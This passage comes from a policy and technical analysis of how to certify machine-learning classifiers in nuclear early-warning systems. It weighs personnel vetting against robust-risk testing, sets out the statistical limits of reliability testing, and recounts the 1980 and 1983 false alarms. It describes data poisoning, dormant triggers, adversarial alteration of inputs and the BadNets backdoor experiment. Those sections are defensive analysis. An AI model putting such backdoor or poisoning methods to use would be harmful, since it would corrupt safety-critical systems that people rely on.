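The same rival would seldom want a false alarm of its own attack, since it would probably provoke a nuclear strike on itself. A third party might want one, such as a terrorist group or a state hoping two enemies would destroy each other. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, on the danger that "malicious third parties" could cause a mistake or miscalculation through nuclear command systems. But a launch classifier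 would be poorly suited to this, because it can only label tracks that the sensors have already found. A false alarm would also require many false tracks whose positions and timing resembled an attack.

More people would benefit from making warnings doubtful. Shaw and colleagues write that an information campaign might aim to provoke a mistaken nuclear retaliation or to undermine a president's confidence in reports of a real attack. A state planning to strike first would welcome the president's hesitation, and so might a weaker state that wanted its opponent to back down. But this could also backfire badly, because American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* warns that leaders who doubt the integrity of their nuclear command systems might lash out in a crisis instead of acting with deliberation.

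An attacker who wanted only to create doubt might not need a backdoor, because a believable rumour of one could be enough and would cost much less. Publishing the classifier's miss rate would not disprove the rumour, since a backdoored classifier could have a very low miss rate. Records showing who built the model, from what data and under whose supervision would be better evidence against the rumour.

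Builders may also have motives unrelated to war. The debts and secrets that worry officials in the Personnel Reliability Program can give an outsider leverage over a software engineer as easily as over a missile officer. A contractor might tune a model to its acceptance test just to win the contract. Nobody would intend a missed attack, but the concealed tuning would make the test score misleading to the buyer.

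The eWeek columnist cites a report by William Safire in the *New York Times* that Western countries sabotaged the Soviet Union's efforts to acquire their technology during the Cold War. Together with the pager attack, this suggests that governments do tamper with their enemies' supplies. But neither case involved a warning system, where a mistake could bring a nuclear attack on the saboteur's own country.

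### How much of the nuclear debate rests on evidence

Nuclear-policy authors raised these dangers before there was much sign of machine learning in warning systems. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control, partly because attackers could deceive it with false inputs or poison its training data. The US State Department later sponsored at least three studies of AI in nuclear systems, including Saltini's and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*.

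CNA's study, which the department also sponsored, contains the most direct statement about early warning. McDonnell and colleagues write that an adversary who manipulated the training data of an early-warning system "could plausibly" lead leaders to escalate. They base this on a literature review and two day-long workshops, and they describe no incident. They give tampering only a few sentences, as one of five technical problems, and the other four can arise without an enemy. They also see AI as a possible defence, because it might help inspectors find defects in a supply chain, including an exploitable software package for an early-warning satellite.

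John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries more about what happens after a component goes wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) argues that errors from flawed models or "adversarial manipulation" could spread through connected systems while people under extreme pressure trust the machines too much. He quotes former Navy secretary Richard Danzig's warning that complex and opaque technologies will produce sabotage as well as accidents. But errors would spread the same way whatever caused the first one, so Shanahan's argument supports stopping that spread more strongly than it supports investigating the people who built the model.

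Other specialists are less worried about early warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop whose participants counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI, at least where older, rule-based software combines the data. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, goes further in an essay for the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with the risk from the present semi-automated system. But in discussing early warning, he does not weigh the risk of tampering or of a missed attack, which is the failure a country striking first would want.

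Advocates of wider vetting have not shown that anyone has tampered with a warning classifier. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists and present their answers as a range of views, not a consensus. Many of those specialists expected new technology to make warnings more reliable. The 2025 workshop's background paper acknowledges that questions about AI in nuclear command remain mostly abstract, but also that discussions often overlook adversaries.

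The evidence that machine learning can be attacked comes from outside nuclear early warning. Hershkovitz's four main cases involve a chatbot, large public datasets, a Russian-linked propaganda network and a study of drug dosing. Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025) reproduces a programme description in which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, acknowledges that researchers have typically tested attacks in simulations or under unusually well-controlled physical conditions. These results show that attacks on learned models are possible, but not how often an enemy would manage one against a classified military system.

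The 1979 training tape alarm was apparently a mistake. In the best-known Soviet case, recounted by Horowitz and colleagues, satellites falsely indicated five American missile launches in 1983, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Nobody has traced either alarm to a saboteur. An official who knew only these cases would spend most of the budget on preventing accidental errors.

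Still, the lack of known sabotage is weaker evidence than it looks. Few learned classifiers have been available to attack, and governments keep most details of their warning systems secret. A successful backdoor would also not appear in the record until somebody used it. Hershkovitz calls the equivalent in training data "dormant poisoning", which stays inactive until a crisis or a particular trigger activates it.

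Proposals to address these worries differ in whom or what they would check. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report, says the Personnel Reliability Program will have to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command. He is mainly concerned with those who operate, maintain and monitor the systems, so covering the people who train the models would be a further step. Shaw and colleagues doubt that such screening is enough even for its present purpose, because it is designed to catch people who are already unreliable, while an adversary can now use personal data to find and manipulate people who were reliable when hired. They suggest cryptographic records that would prove exactly which data went into a model. These records would reveal whether data had been substituted later, but not whether the original data had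 been falsified.

In its own policy options, the Federation puts more weight on testing. It calls for a regime designed specifically for nuclear AI that would examine deliberate manipulation and cybersecurity together with false alarms, reliability and human operators' performance. Under this regime, an inspector could count a wrong answer against the classifier without first deciding whether a bug or a Trojan horse caused it.

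## The case for one certificate that counts attacks as failures

Some people accept that enemies and saboteurs matter but see no need for a separate kind of vetting. They would count a wrong answer as a failure whoever caused it, and the certificate would state how often the classifier fails under attack. They could widen the reliability test to include attacks, or test the model for reliability alone and leave stopping attackers to other specialists.

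### Attack as an operating condition

Engineers certify a part as reliable only under stated conditions, such as a range of temperatures, voltages and vibration for a radar component. An official can add enemy action to those conditions without changing the definition of reliability. The classifier's lack of goals then makes no difference, because the certificate concerns wrong answers rather than loyalty.

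Engineers can estimate how often hot days occur and average over good days and bad ones, but this method doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker looks for the worst case and causes it.

Ordinary risk is the average error over the operational profile, the mix of inputs that engineers expect the system to meet in use. Let *x* be a track from that profile, *y* its true label and *f*(*x*) the label that the classifier gives it. The error is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, so

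ordinary risk = average of error(*f*(*x*), *y*).

Robust risk needs a description of the attacker as well. Let *V*(*x*) be the set of all versions of the track that a stated attacker could produce, including the unaltered one. Then

robust risk = average of [the largest error(*f*(*x*′), *y*) for any *x*′ in *V*(*x*)].

Robust risk counts a track as an error if the classifier misclassifies any version of it within the attacker's reach, even if it classifies the original correctly. Robust risk can never be lower than ordinary risk, because the attacker can always leave the track unchanged.

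In an invented example, two classifiers each sort tracks by a single measurement. As in the earlier threshold example, the readings form two equal bell curves, and here the threshold lies halfway between them. The centres are six standard deviations apart for the first classifier and four for the second. An enemy can lower a launch's reading by up to five standard deviations on the first measurement, but by only half a standard deviation on the second.

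| | Launches missed per 1,000, no attack | Launches missed per 1,000, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 1.3 | 977 |
| Second classifier | 23 | 67 |

The first classifier looks about 17 times better on the ordinary test but misses nearly everything under attack. Over a long period, the second classifier misses fewer launches if the enemy alters more than about 2.3 per cent of them. That share might be zero in peacetime and close to 100 per cent in a surprise attack, so a certificate for a warning system should give separate figures for the ordinary test and for performance under attack.

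The same formula can cover a backdoor. If *V*(*x*) includes tracks that carry the trigger, a backdoored model has a high robust risk, whoever tampered with it. That risk is hard to measure because testers would have to find the trigger or prove that no alteration within a stated range changes the label, a guarantee researchers call certified robustness.

### Dividing the work

Both formulas assume that the model in service is the one the official approved. If somebody swaps the weights during an update, the certificate no longer describes the software in use. The division-of-labour reply is to assign each danger to the people who know how to handle it. The model gets a reliability certificate, its builders are vetted, and security engineers protect the data stores, training computers and update channels between the builders and the model.

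No author seems to set out this reply in full. Browne and Bailey (2025) come closest in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*. They propose five criteria for narrow military AI, including target recognition and sensor fusion: alignment with commanders' goals, test evidence, governance, data and human readiness. A system would have to meet a minimum standard on every one, so excellent test scores could not make up for poor data. Governance includes version control, independent audits and contract terms that let the military inspect and update the model. But human readiness covers the operators' training and trust, not the builders' honesty, so a nuclear organisation would have to add the personnel vetting itself.

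Recent Pentagon software rules protect part of the path. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, since 8 September 2026 software teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. This record joins the evidence officials use to trace AI-driven components. The rules deal mainly with AI coding tools, and an archive of infrared tracks may not count as data used to "generate" software.

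Dividing the work also creates gaps between the specialists. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that passes two separate reviews and remains open to attack. A security team looks for familiar software weaknesses but does not test altered inputs. A safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, unaware that a malicious sensor feed could make the robot move dangerously. This is a good reason to want one certificate, or at least one official who reads all the separate ones.

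### How far official practice goes

Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, propose claims-based assurance as the remedy. The developer supports a claim about the system with a structured argument and evidence, such as the provenance of the training data or the results of cybersecurity tests. The top-level claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Kapusta and colleagues treat adversarial threats as an external cause of risk, to be assessed with the other causes. Approval also depends on continued checking, because AI systems and their surroundings change after deployment.

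Two of their definitions would cause trouble in early warning. If a developer limited the scope to tracks that nobody had altered, a classifier could miss every disguised missile without contradicting the claim. Their definition of risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, and the probability of sabotage is unknown. Robust risk avoids that problem by assuming the attack takes place, but then it gives no guidance on how much to spend on preventing it.

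The current US directive on autonomous weapons already counts attacks as failures. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists human error, coding mistakes, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration into the industrial supply chain" among the causes of failure. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that testers have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. The weapon may need a new approval if the countermeasures expected from an enemy change substantially.

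The directive also requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries". This is close to robust risk, but the directive covers only "realistic and practicable countermeasures" and gives no formula or maximum failure rate. It requires that systems be protected against tampering and that staff be able to audit data sources, as the division-of-labour reply would, but it sets no rules for vetting the people who build the software.

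An early-warning classifier probably falls outside the directive, which excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The Department of Defense also measures success mainly by how rarely a weapon attacks something its operators did not intend. But a weapon must still meet its mission objectives, so one that never fired would not satisfy the directive. Officials who adapted the directive for early warning would need a similar condition for missed launches.

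A revision of the directive is overdue. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon was still working on the text later that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on The Washington Post. No new version had appeared publicly by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked in a letter how the department would balance rapid adoption against the risk of foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths.

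The memorandum applies to AI across the national security agencies, so unlike the directive, it should cover early warning. It calls for AI that is both reliable and robust, which it defines separately. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, while robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. The White House also gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI in national security, for review before any publication. The memorandum's suggestions for working with AI companies include joint exercises in attacking AI systems and help with personnel vetting, so federal policy already combines testing with checks on people.

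NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for threat models. It classifies attacks by the type of AI, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It classes both altered inputs and backdoors as violations of integrity, which suits a certificate concerned with wrong answers. It does not cover ordinary inaccuracy, and it does not recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends too much on the use, so an official who adopts its categories of attack still has to set the pass mark.

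Pentagon practice lags behind these documents. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo without the force of a department instruction. Still, officials would rely on monitoring after deployment to notice that a threat model had gone out of date.

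The team responsible for this work is also understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that it had filled three of its 10 posts in February 2026. The team is part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Federation of American Scientists wants that office and Strategic Command to take charge of assessing AI risks in nuclear command.

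A common international standard is unlikely, even for reliability alone. In September 2026, the United States and Russia secured the removal of requirements that autonomous weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" from draft UN rules, according to *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a summary of The Washington Post's reporting by the Ukrainian agency UNN.

### A real disagreement or a dispute about a word

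Suppose a launch classifier has passed every test and been in service for a year. Investigators then discover that an engineer on the training team was taking money from a foreign intelligence service, but they find no sign that anyone changed the model.

Someone who thinks measured performance is enough has no reason to act, because the error rates have not changed. An advocate of wider vetting would withdraw the classifier until an independent team had rebuilt it. An official who treats attack as an operating condition would first check whether the threat model included the classifier's builders. If it did, the certificate would need new evidence that this classifier has no backdoor. Under the division of labour, the classifier would keep its reliability certificate but would be taken out of service because personnel vetting had failed.

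The disagreement with the reliability-only view is substantive because it changes what the official does. Defenders of that view could extend "stated conditions" to include sabotage by builders, but they would then be conceding that certification must cover sabotage and keeping only the word "reliability".

Much of the disagreement with advocates of wider vetting is about organisation, because both sides might withdraw the same classifier and differ only over which office orders the withdrawal. The remaining factual question is how far tests can lower the upper bound on the model's robust risk against a dishonest builder. Before anyone has looked for a backdoor, the official knows only that this risk lies between the model's ordinary risk and 1. If tests can lower the upper bound far enough, a certificate can rest on evidence about the model alone, and vetting the builders adds little. Otherwise,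 the official has to rely on evidence about the builders, and the single certificate has to combine that evidence with the test results.

### Who counts as an attacker

The main objection is that such a certificate is only as good as its threat model. In the example of the two classifiers, suppose the enemy can lower the first measurement by one standard deviation instead of five. The first classifier then misses 23 launches per 1,000 under attack instead of 977, fewer than the 67 the second still misses. The second does better only if the enemy can lower the measurement by more than 1.5 standard deviations. Testing the classifiers cannot show how far the enemy can lower it, because that depends on what another country can build.

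Deciding which makers to include is harder still. Applying the headings that Vassilev and colleagues use to two possible attackers shows how different the tests would have to be:

| | Foreign missile force | Dishonest engineer on the training team |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | In use | Training or an update |
| Goal | A missed launch | A missed launch |
| Capabilities | Can change what the sensor sees | Can change the data, the code or the weights |
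| Knowledge of the model | Probably partial | Nearly complete |

A certificate that considered only the missile force could be entirely correct and give no protection against the engineer.

The White House takes a broad view of who belongs on the list. Its memorandum tells agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore belongs on the list because of what it could do, whatever its motives, much as the Personnel Reliability Program sorts jobs by the opportunities they give their holders to do harm. But agencies may rely on contract clauses to prevent such interference, and a clause would not stop an engineer who had already decided to break the law.

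The list could also grow long, because it might have to include everyone from the staff who label tracks to the makers of chips. AI coding tools now belong there too. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's new software rules require a human to approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. No classifier could pass if the official assumes that everyone on the list might be hostile and has unlimited access. If the list is empty, robust risk is the same as ordinary risk, so the certificate adds nothing to an ordinary test.

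Neither the contractor nor the programme office should write the list. The contractor has an interest in staying off it, and a programme office that is late delivering its software may be glad to agree. Publishing the list would help a saboteur by showing which attacks the testers had ignored, but if it stays secret, outsiders cannot judge what the certificate is worth.

Defenders of the single certificate can answer that the other positions also depend on assumptions about attackers. Officials who test only for ordinary errors assume there are no attackers, and officials who vet builders still have to decide which builders to vet. A written threat model at least lets a second official challenge these choices before a crew relies on the classifier.

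## How much testing can show about false alarms and missed launches

Even if nobody is trying to tamper with a launch classifier or deceive it, an official who signs a reliability certificate has to know how much data would support the failure rate written on it. Showing that the rate is low enough for early warning often takes more data than anyone has.

### The rule of three

A classifier has some unknown probability *p* of calling a harmless heat event, such as a fire or a gas flare, a launch. Testers run it on *n* such events and see no mistakes. If the trials are independent and *p* stays the same throughout, the chance of that clean result is

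(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The testers want the largest *p* that they can still believe after a clean run. By convention, they reject any value that would have made a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials. When *n* is large, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e^(−*np*), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the limit is roughly

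*p* = 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers have discussed it since 1975, and drug regulators use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial patient has had.

Suppose early-warning satellites see 1,000 heat events a day, and the official wants no more than one false launch call in ten years. Ten years contain 3.65 million events, so *p*, the chance of a false call per event, has to be below 1 in 3.65 million. By the rule of three, the testers need three times that many events without a mistake, or about 11 million, which would take 30 years to collect.

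A computer that took a tenth of a second per event could replay all 11 million in 13 days, so testing is limited by the number of recorded events rather than by computing time. Only events that the model did not train on count. More satellites would produce more recordings, but recordings of the same fire by ten satellites are not ten independent trials. The count also restarts at zero each time the model is retrained.

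A few mistakes during the test make the requirement much heavier:

| False launch calls during the test | Years of data needed to show fewer than one in ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 47 |
| 2 | 63 |
| 5 | 105 |

The test can also reject a good classifier. One that averaged a false call every 20 years would be twice as good as the goal requires, yet it would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, recommends choosing the number of test cases to limit both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of failing a good one. The testers would need about 194 years of data, and would have to allow up to 12 false calls, to give this classifier about an 80 per cent chance of passing while giving one that only just fails the goal a 5 per cent chance.

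### What share of alarms would be real

Even when the false alarm rate is low, most alarms can be false. Suppose, again for illustration, that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and that the whole warning system, after all its checks, produces one false alarm every ten years. Over 1,000 years there would be 100 false alarms and one real one, so about 1 per cent of alarms would be real, even if the system never missed an attack.

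Cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 years would raise the share of alarms that are real to half. For 99 per cent to be real, false alarms would have to come less than once in 99,000 years, and showing that by testing alone would take about 300,000 years without a false alarm.

Real Cold War figures show a similar imbalance. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported to the Senate that American duty officers held 3,703 routine telephone conferences to assess warning data between January 1979 and June 1980, mostly about heat sources and other events that were not threatening. The officers held another 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Four events in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers, and none was an attack. The final stage, a missile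 attack conference that includes the president, had never taken place.

By the rule of three, 18 months without a false missile attack conference show only that the average rate of such conferences is below two a year, with 95% confidence.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on politics. Suppose that in one week of an extreme crisis the chance of attack rose to 1 in 10, while the system still produced one false alarm every ten years. An alarm that week would be about 98 per cent likely to be real. Officers could therefore be right to doubt an alarm one month and to believe one from the same software the next, and testing the software would not show which response was right. They would also have more reason to believe a false alarm during the crisis than at other times.

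### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Civil aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, because regulators wanted flight computers to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

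One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent after six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers tested 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicted. One reason, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini,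 1993), is that some inputs are hard for everybody. A sunlit cloud that fools one launch classifier may well fool another that a different team trained on the same archive.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A program that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need little more than a year of testing to meet the aviation target. A launch classifier partly fits this exception. A goal of one false call in ten years, about 1 in 90,000 per hour, is also much easier to meet than the aviation target, and Butler and Finelli would class it as moderate reliability. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably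 not in all.

Given a long enough archive, testing could support a modest claim about a classifier's false calls. It could not directly show that a system meets the limit on accidental launch that Saltini and Pan propose, because that would take 30 million years without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by another route. They ask what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should expect after watching it run without failure for a time *t*₀. Their answer is that the chance of its running for a further time *t* is

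*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If the official waited 30 years and the classifier in the example made no false calls in that time, there would still be a one in four chance of a false call in the next ten years.

They also found that debugging brings smaller and smaller gains, because the bugs that cause the most failures appear first. In tests of one command and control system, increasing the total testing time almost twelvefold lengthened the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. Other researchers had found that about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

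They advise designing the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be this reliable. They cite British nuclear power guidelines that did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who applied the same principle to a warning system would expect its classifier to make mistakes and rely on other safeguards to stop them.

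### Adding what the inspectors already know

Officials usually have some opinion of a classifier before testing begins. It may resemble an older one that worked well, or its builders may have a good record. Statisticians can combine such evidence with test results, which may shorten the test.

It is hard to avoid claiming more prior knowledge than the evidence supports. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a cautious method in which the assessor states only the few beliefs that have strong support, such as a 90 per cent chance that the failure rate is below a certain level. The assessor then considers every set of beliefs consistent with those statements and uses the one least favourable to the software.

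*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses this approach for driverless cars, and concludes that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the necessary test driving to a feasible amount. The same sum for the launch classifier, with invented starting beliefs, looks like this:

| Initial confidence that the classifier makes at most one false call in 100 years | Clean years needed for 95 per cent confidence that it makes at most one in ten |
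|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 33 |
| 80 per cent | 17 |
| 90 per cent | 8 |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

An official who starts out 90 per cent confident needs 22 fewer years of testing than the rule of three requires. As the last row shows, someone who is already 95 per cent sure of the stronger claim needs no test to be 95 per cent sure of the weaker one. The test is shorter because of the official's starting belief, so the official has to justify that belief.

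A record of past successes is limited evidence that the next project will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* projects so far, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give about 92 per cent, and even that assumes the next project is like the others and that somebody has verified the first ten successes.

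Salako and Muhammad's examples of usable evidence include the quality of the development process and the expertise of the development team. Anyone hoping to certify a classifier by its measured performance alone would therefore have to assess at least its developers' competence, and trust that their documents are honest, to make the test short enough to carry out.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that when test results may depend on one another, an assessor who starts with too little confidence can end up less confident after a long run of successes, because the run might mean only that the tests were all alike. Each failure also adds a great deal to the testing required.

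Putting software into service in stages is a more promising way to use prior evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on driverless cars in which engineers limit the risk at first and relax the limits as safe operation builds confidence. It also covers methods for carrying some of the evidence from an old version over to an improved one. A warning centre could run a new classifier alongside the existing software for several years before any crew relied on it. Testers would then have a good count of false alarms but a much poorer count of missed launches.

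### Why misses are harder to measure

Satellites detect harmless heat sources every day, but launches are rare. To show that a classifier misses fewer than 1 launch in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 launches without a miss. They might reach that number by counting every space rocket, test missile and short-range missile that the satellites have recorded, but they would have to assume that all of these are equally easy for the classifier to detect.

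An official who does not accept that assumption has to look at each type separately. Suppose the satellites have recorded 20 test flights of a new foreign missile, and the classifier recognised them all. The upper limit on its miss rate for that missile is still about 14 per cent. If the country tests the missile five times a year, reaching 3,000 flights would take almost 600 more years.

Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. Operators know an alarm was false within about half an hour, when no missile arrives, but they learn of a missed launch only if another sensor detected it or somebody announces it. Otherwise, the archive may list the launch as a false track, and testers will then count the classifier's mistake as a correct answer.

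The sample size for a large nuclear attack is zero, so the rule's exact formula gives no limit below 100 per cent. Test flights and space launches usually leave familiar sites one or a few at a time. In an attack, hundreds of missiles might be launched together from silos and from submarines in unexpected places, and some sensors might already be damaged.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands during a training exercise in March 1980. The calculated range of possible impact points for one of them was so unusual that American officers called a threat assessment conference. A classifier that labelled the missiles as launches would have been right, even though there was no attack.

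Simulation can supply the missing attacks, and a classifier could be tested on a million simulated missiles in an afternoon. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. But they pointed out that the main doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulated plumes differ from real ones in a way that would fool the classifier, running more simulated launches will not reduce that chance.

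US Strategic Command faces a similar shortage of real events when it estimates whether its own weapons would work. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines the command's 2020 instruction on testing, which covers weapons and crews rather than warning sensors. The instruction allows ground and laboratory tests, including simulated missile launches, and requires the tested weapons to be a true random sample of the deployed force over the long term. The required numbers of tests are secret, but a service that cannot carry out enough must state in writing what risk this creates. It would be sensible to require such a statement in a classifier's certificate too. Hayes thinks Strategic Command's methods may still overstate how reliable the weapons system would be in wartime.

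### June 1980 and September 1983

Two serious false alarms show how a system can fail without anyone intending harm, and in ways a good test record would not have predicted.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD, the supposed source of the warning, saw nothing on its own screens. The Pentagon's display then showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had apparently landed. Officers called a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

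Defense Secretary Harold Brown described these events to President Carter in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which also reported a six-second false display on 28 May. After the 3 June alarm, engineers changed the software to recognise the error if it recurred. On 6 June, NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault when false missiles appeared again. The new software did not catch them at once, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

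The cause was a faulty chip in a small computer that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* puts its price at 46 cents. NORAD checked that its lines worked by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

Duty officers quickly realised that the warnings were false. The radars and satellites had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not come close to nuclear war. But the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) stated that the recent false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis.

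The rule of three assumes that *p* stays the same, and here it did not. NORAD's lines had carried blank messages continuously, so by mid-May the equipment would have had an enormous number of apparent successes, but these could not have revealed that a chip was about to fail. NORAD officials thought that computer and communications faults produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them until June 1980.

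The remedies depended little on further testing. NORAD stopped using the warning format for line checks, added software to compare outgoing messages with the data behind them, and gave its own staff a display of what it was sending. According to the GAO, inadequate software checks on outgoing messages had been part of the problem. These changes did not end false alarms. The GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, reports that false events were still occurring.

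The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, in which Stanislav Petrov dismissed a report of five American missiles, began with a sensor error. The Soviet government published no investigation comparable to the American ones, so the details depend largely on what officers recalled years later. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds, at an unlucky angle to the satellites, looked like missile plumes. Petrov later said he doubted the warning partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles.

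On that explanation, nothing had broken, but the software encountered a rare combination of sun, cloud and orbit that its earlier tests had evidently not covered. If such an alignment occurs only a few times in a satellite's life, testing on thousands of ordinary clouds will not show how the software handles it, although engineers who think of it in advance can simulate it.

After the 1980 alarms, Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. A high false alarm rate can therefore cause missed launches even when the classifier labels every launch correctly.

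### Test events and real events

All these calculations also assume that testers draw events in the same proportions as the system will meet them in use. Littlewood and Strigini state this as a condition of any prediction from testing. The assumption often fails even when no adversary interferes, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often do not follow the mix that a system meets in use. Strategic Command's definition of weapon system reliability, which Hayes quotes, explicitly excludes "the effects of enemy action".

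If a kind of event occurs naturally only once in 100 million events, a test on 11 million events has a 90 per cent chance of including no examples of it. The classifier could get every such event wrong and still easily meet the goal of one false call in ten years. But an adversary who knows of that weakness can produce the event on purpose, whenever and as often as they like.

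## Whether testing can find a backdoor left by a builder

A dishonest builder can put a weakness into the classifier during training instead of searching for a natural one. The backdoored classifier labels tracks much as a clean one does, except when a track contains the trigger. If the testers' archive has no such tracks, the two classifiers will get almost the same score, however carefully the testers measure it. Thompson's tampered compiler would have passed ordinary tests for the same reason.

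### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that a builder can leave a backdoor in a neural network, the kind of layered model behind most modern image recognition. They imagined a customer who sends a network design and training images to an outside firm, and accepts the finished network only if it does well enough on other images the customer kept back.

Their first experiment used handwritten digits. They added mislabelled copies of some training images, with bright pixels in one corner as the trigger, and trained a standard network on the expanded set. It misread 0.48 per cent of unmarked digits, compared with 0.50 per cent for an honestly trained network. When the pixels were present, it gave the attacker's chosen label more than 99 per cent of the time.

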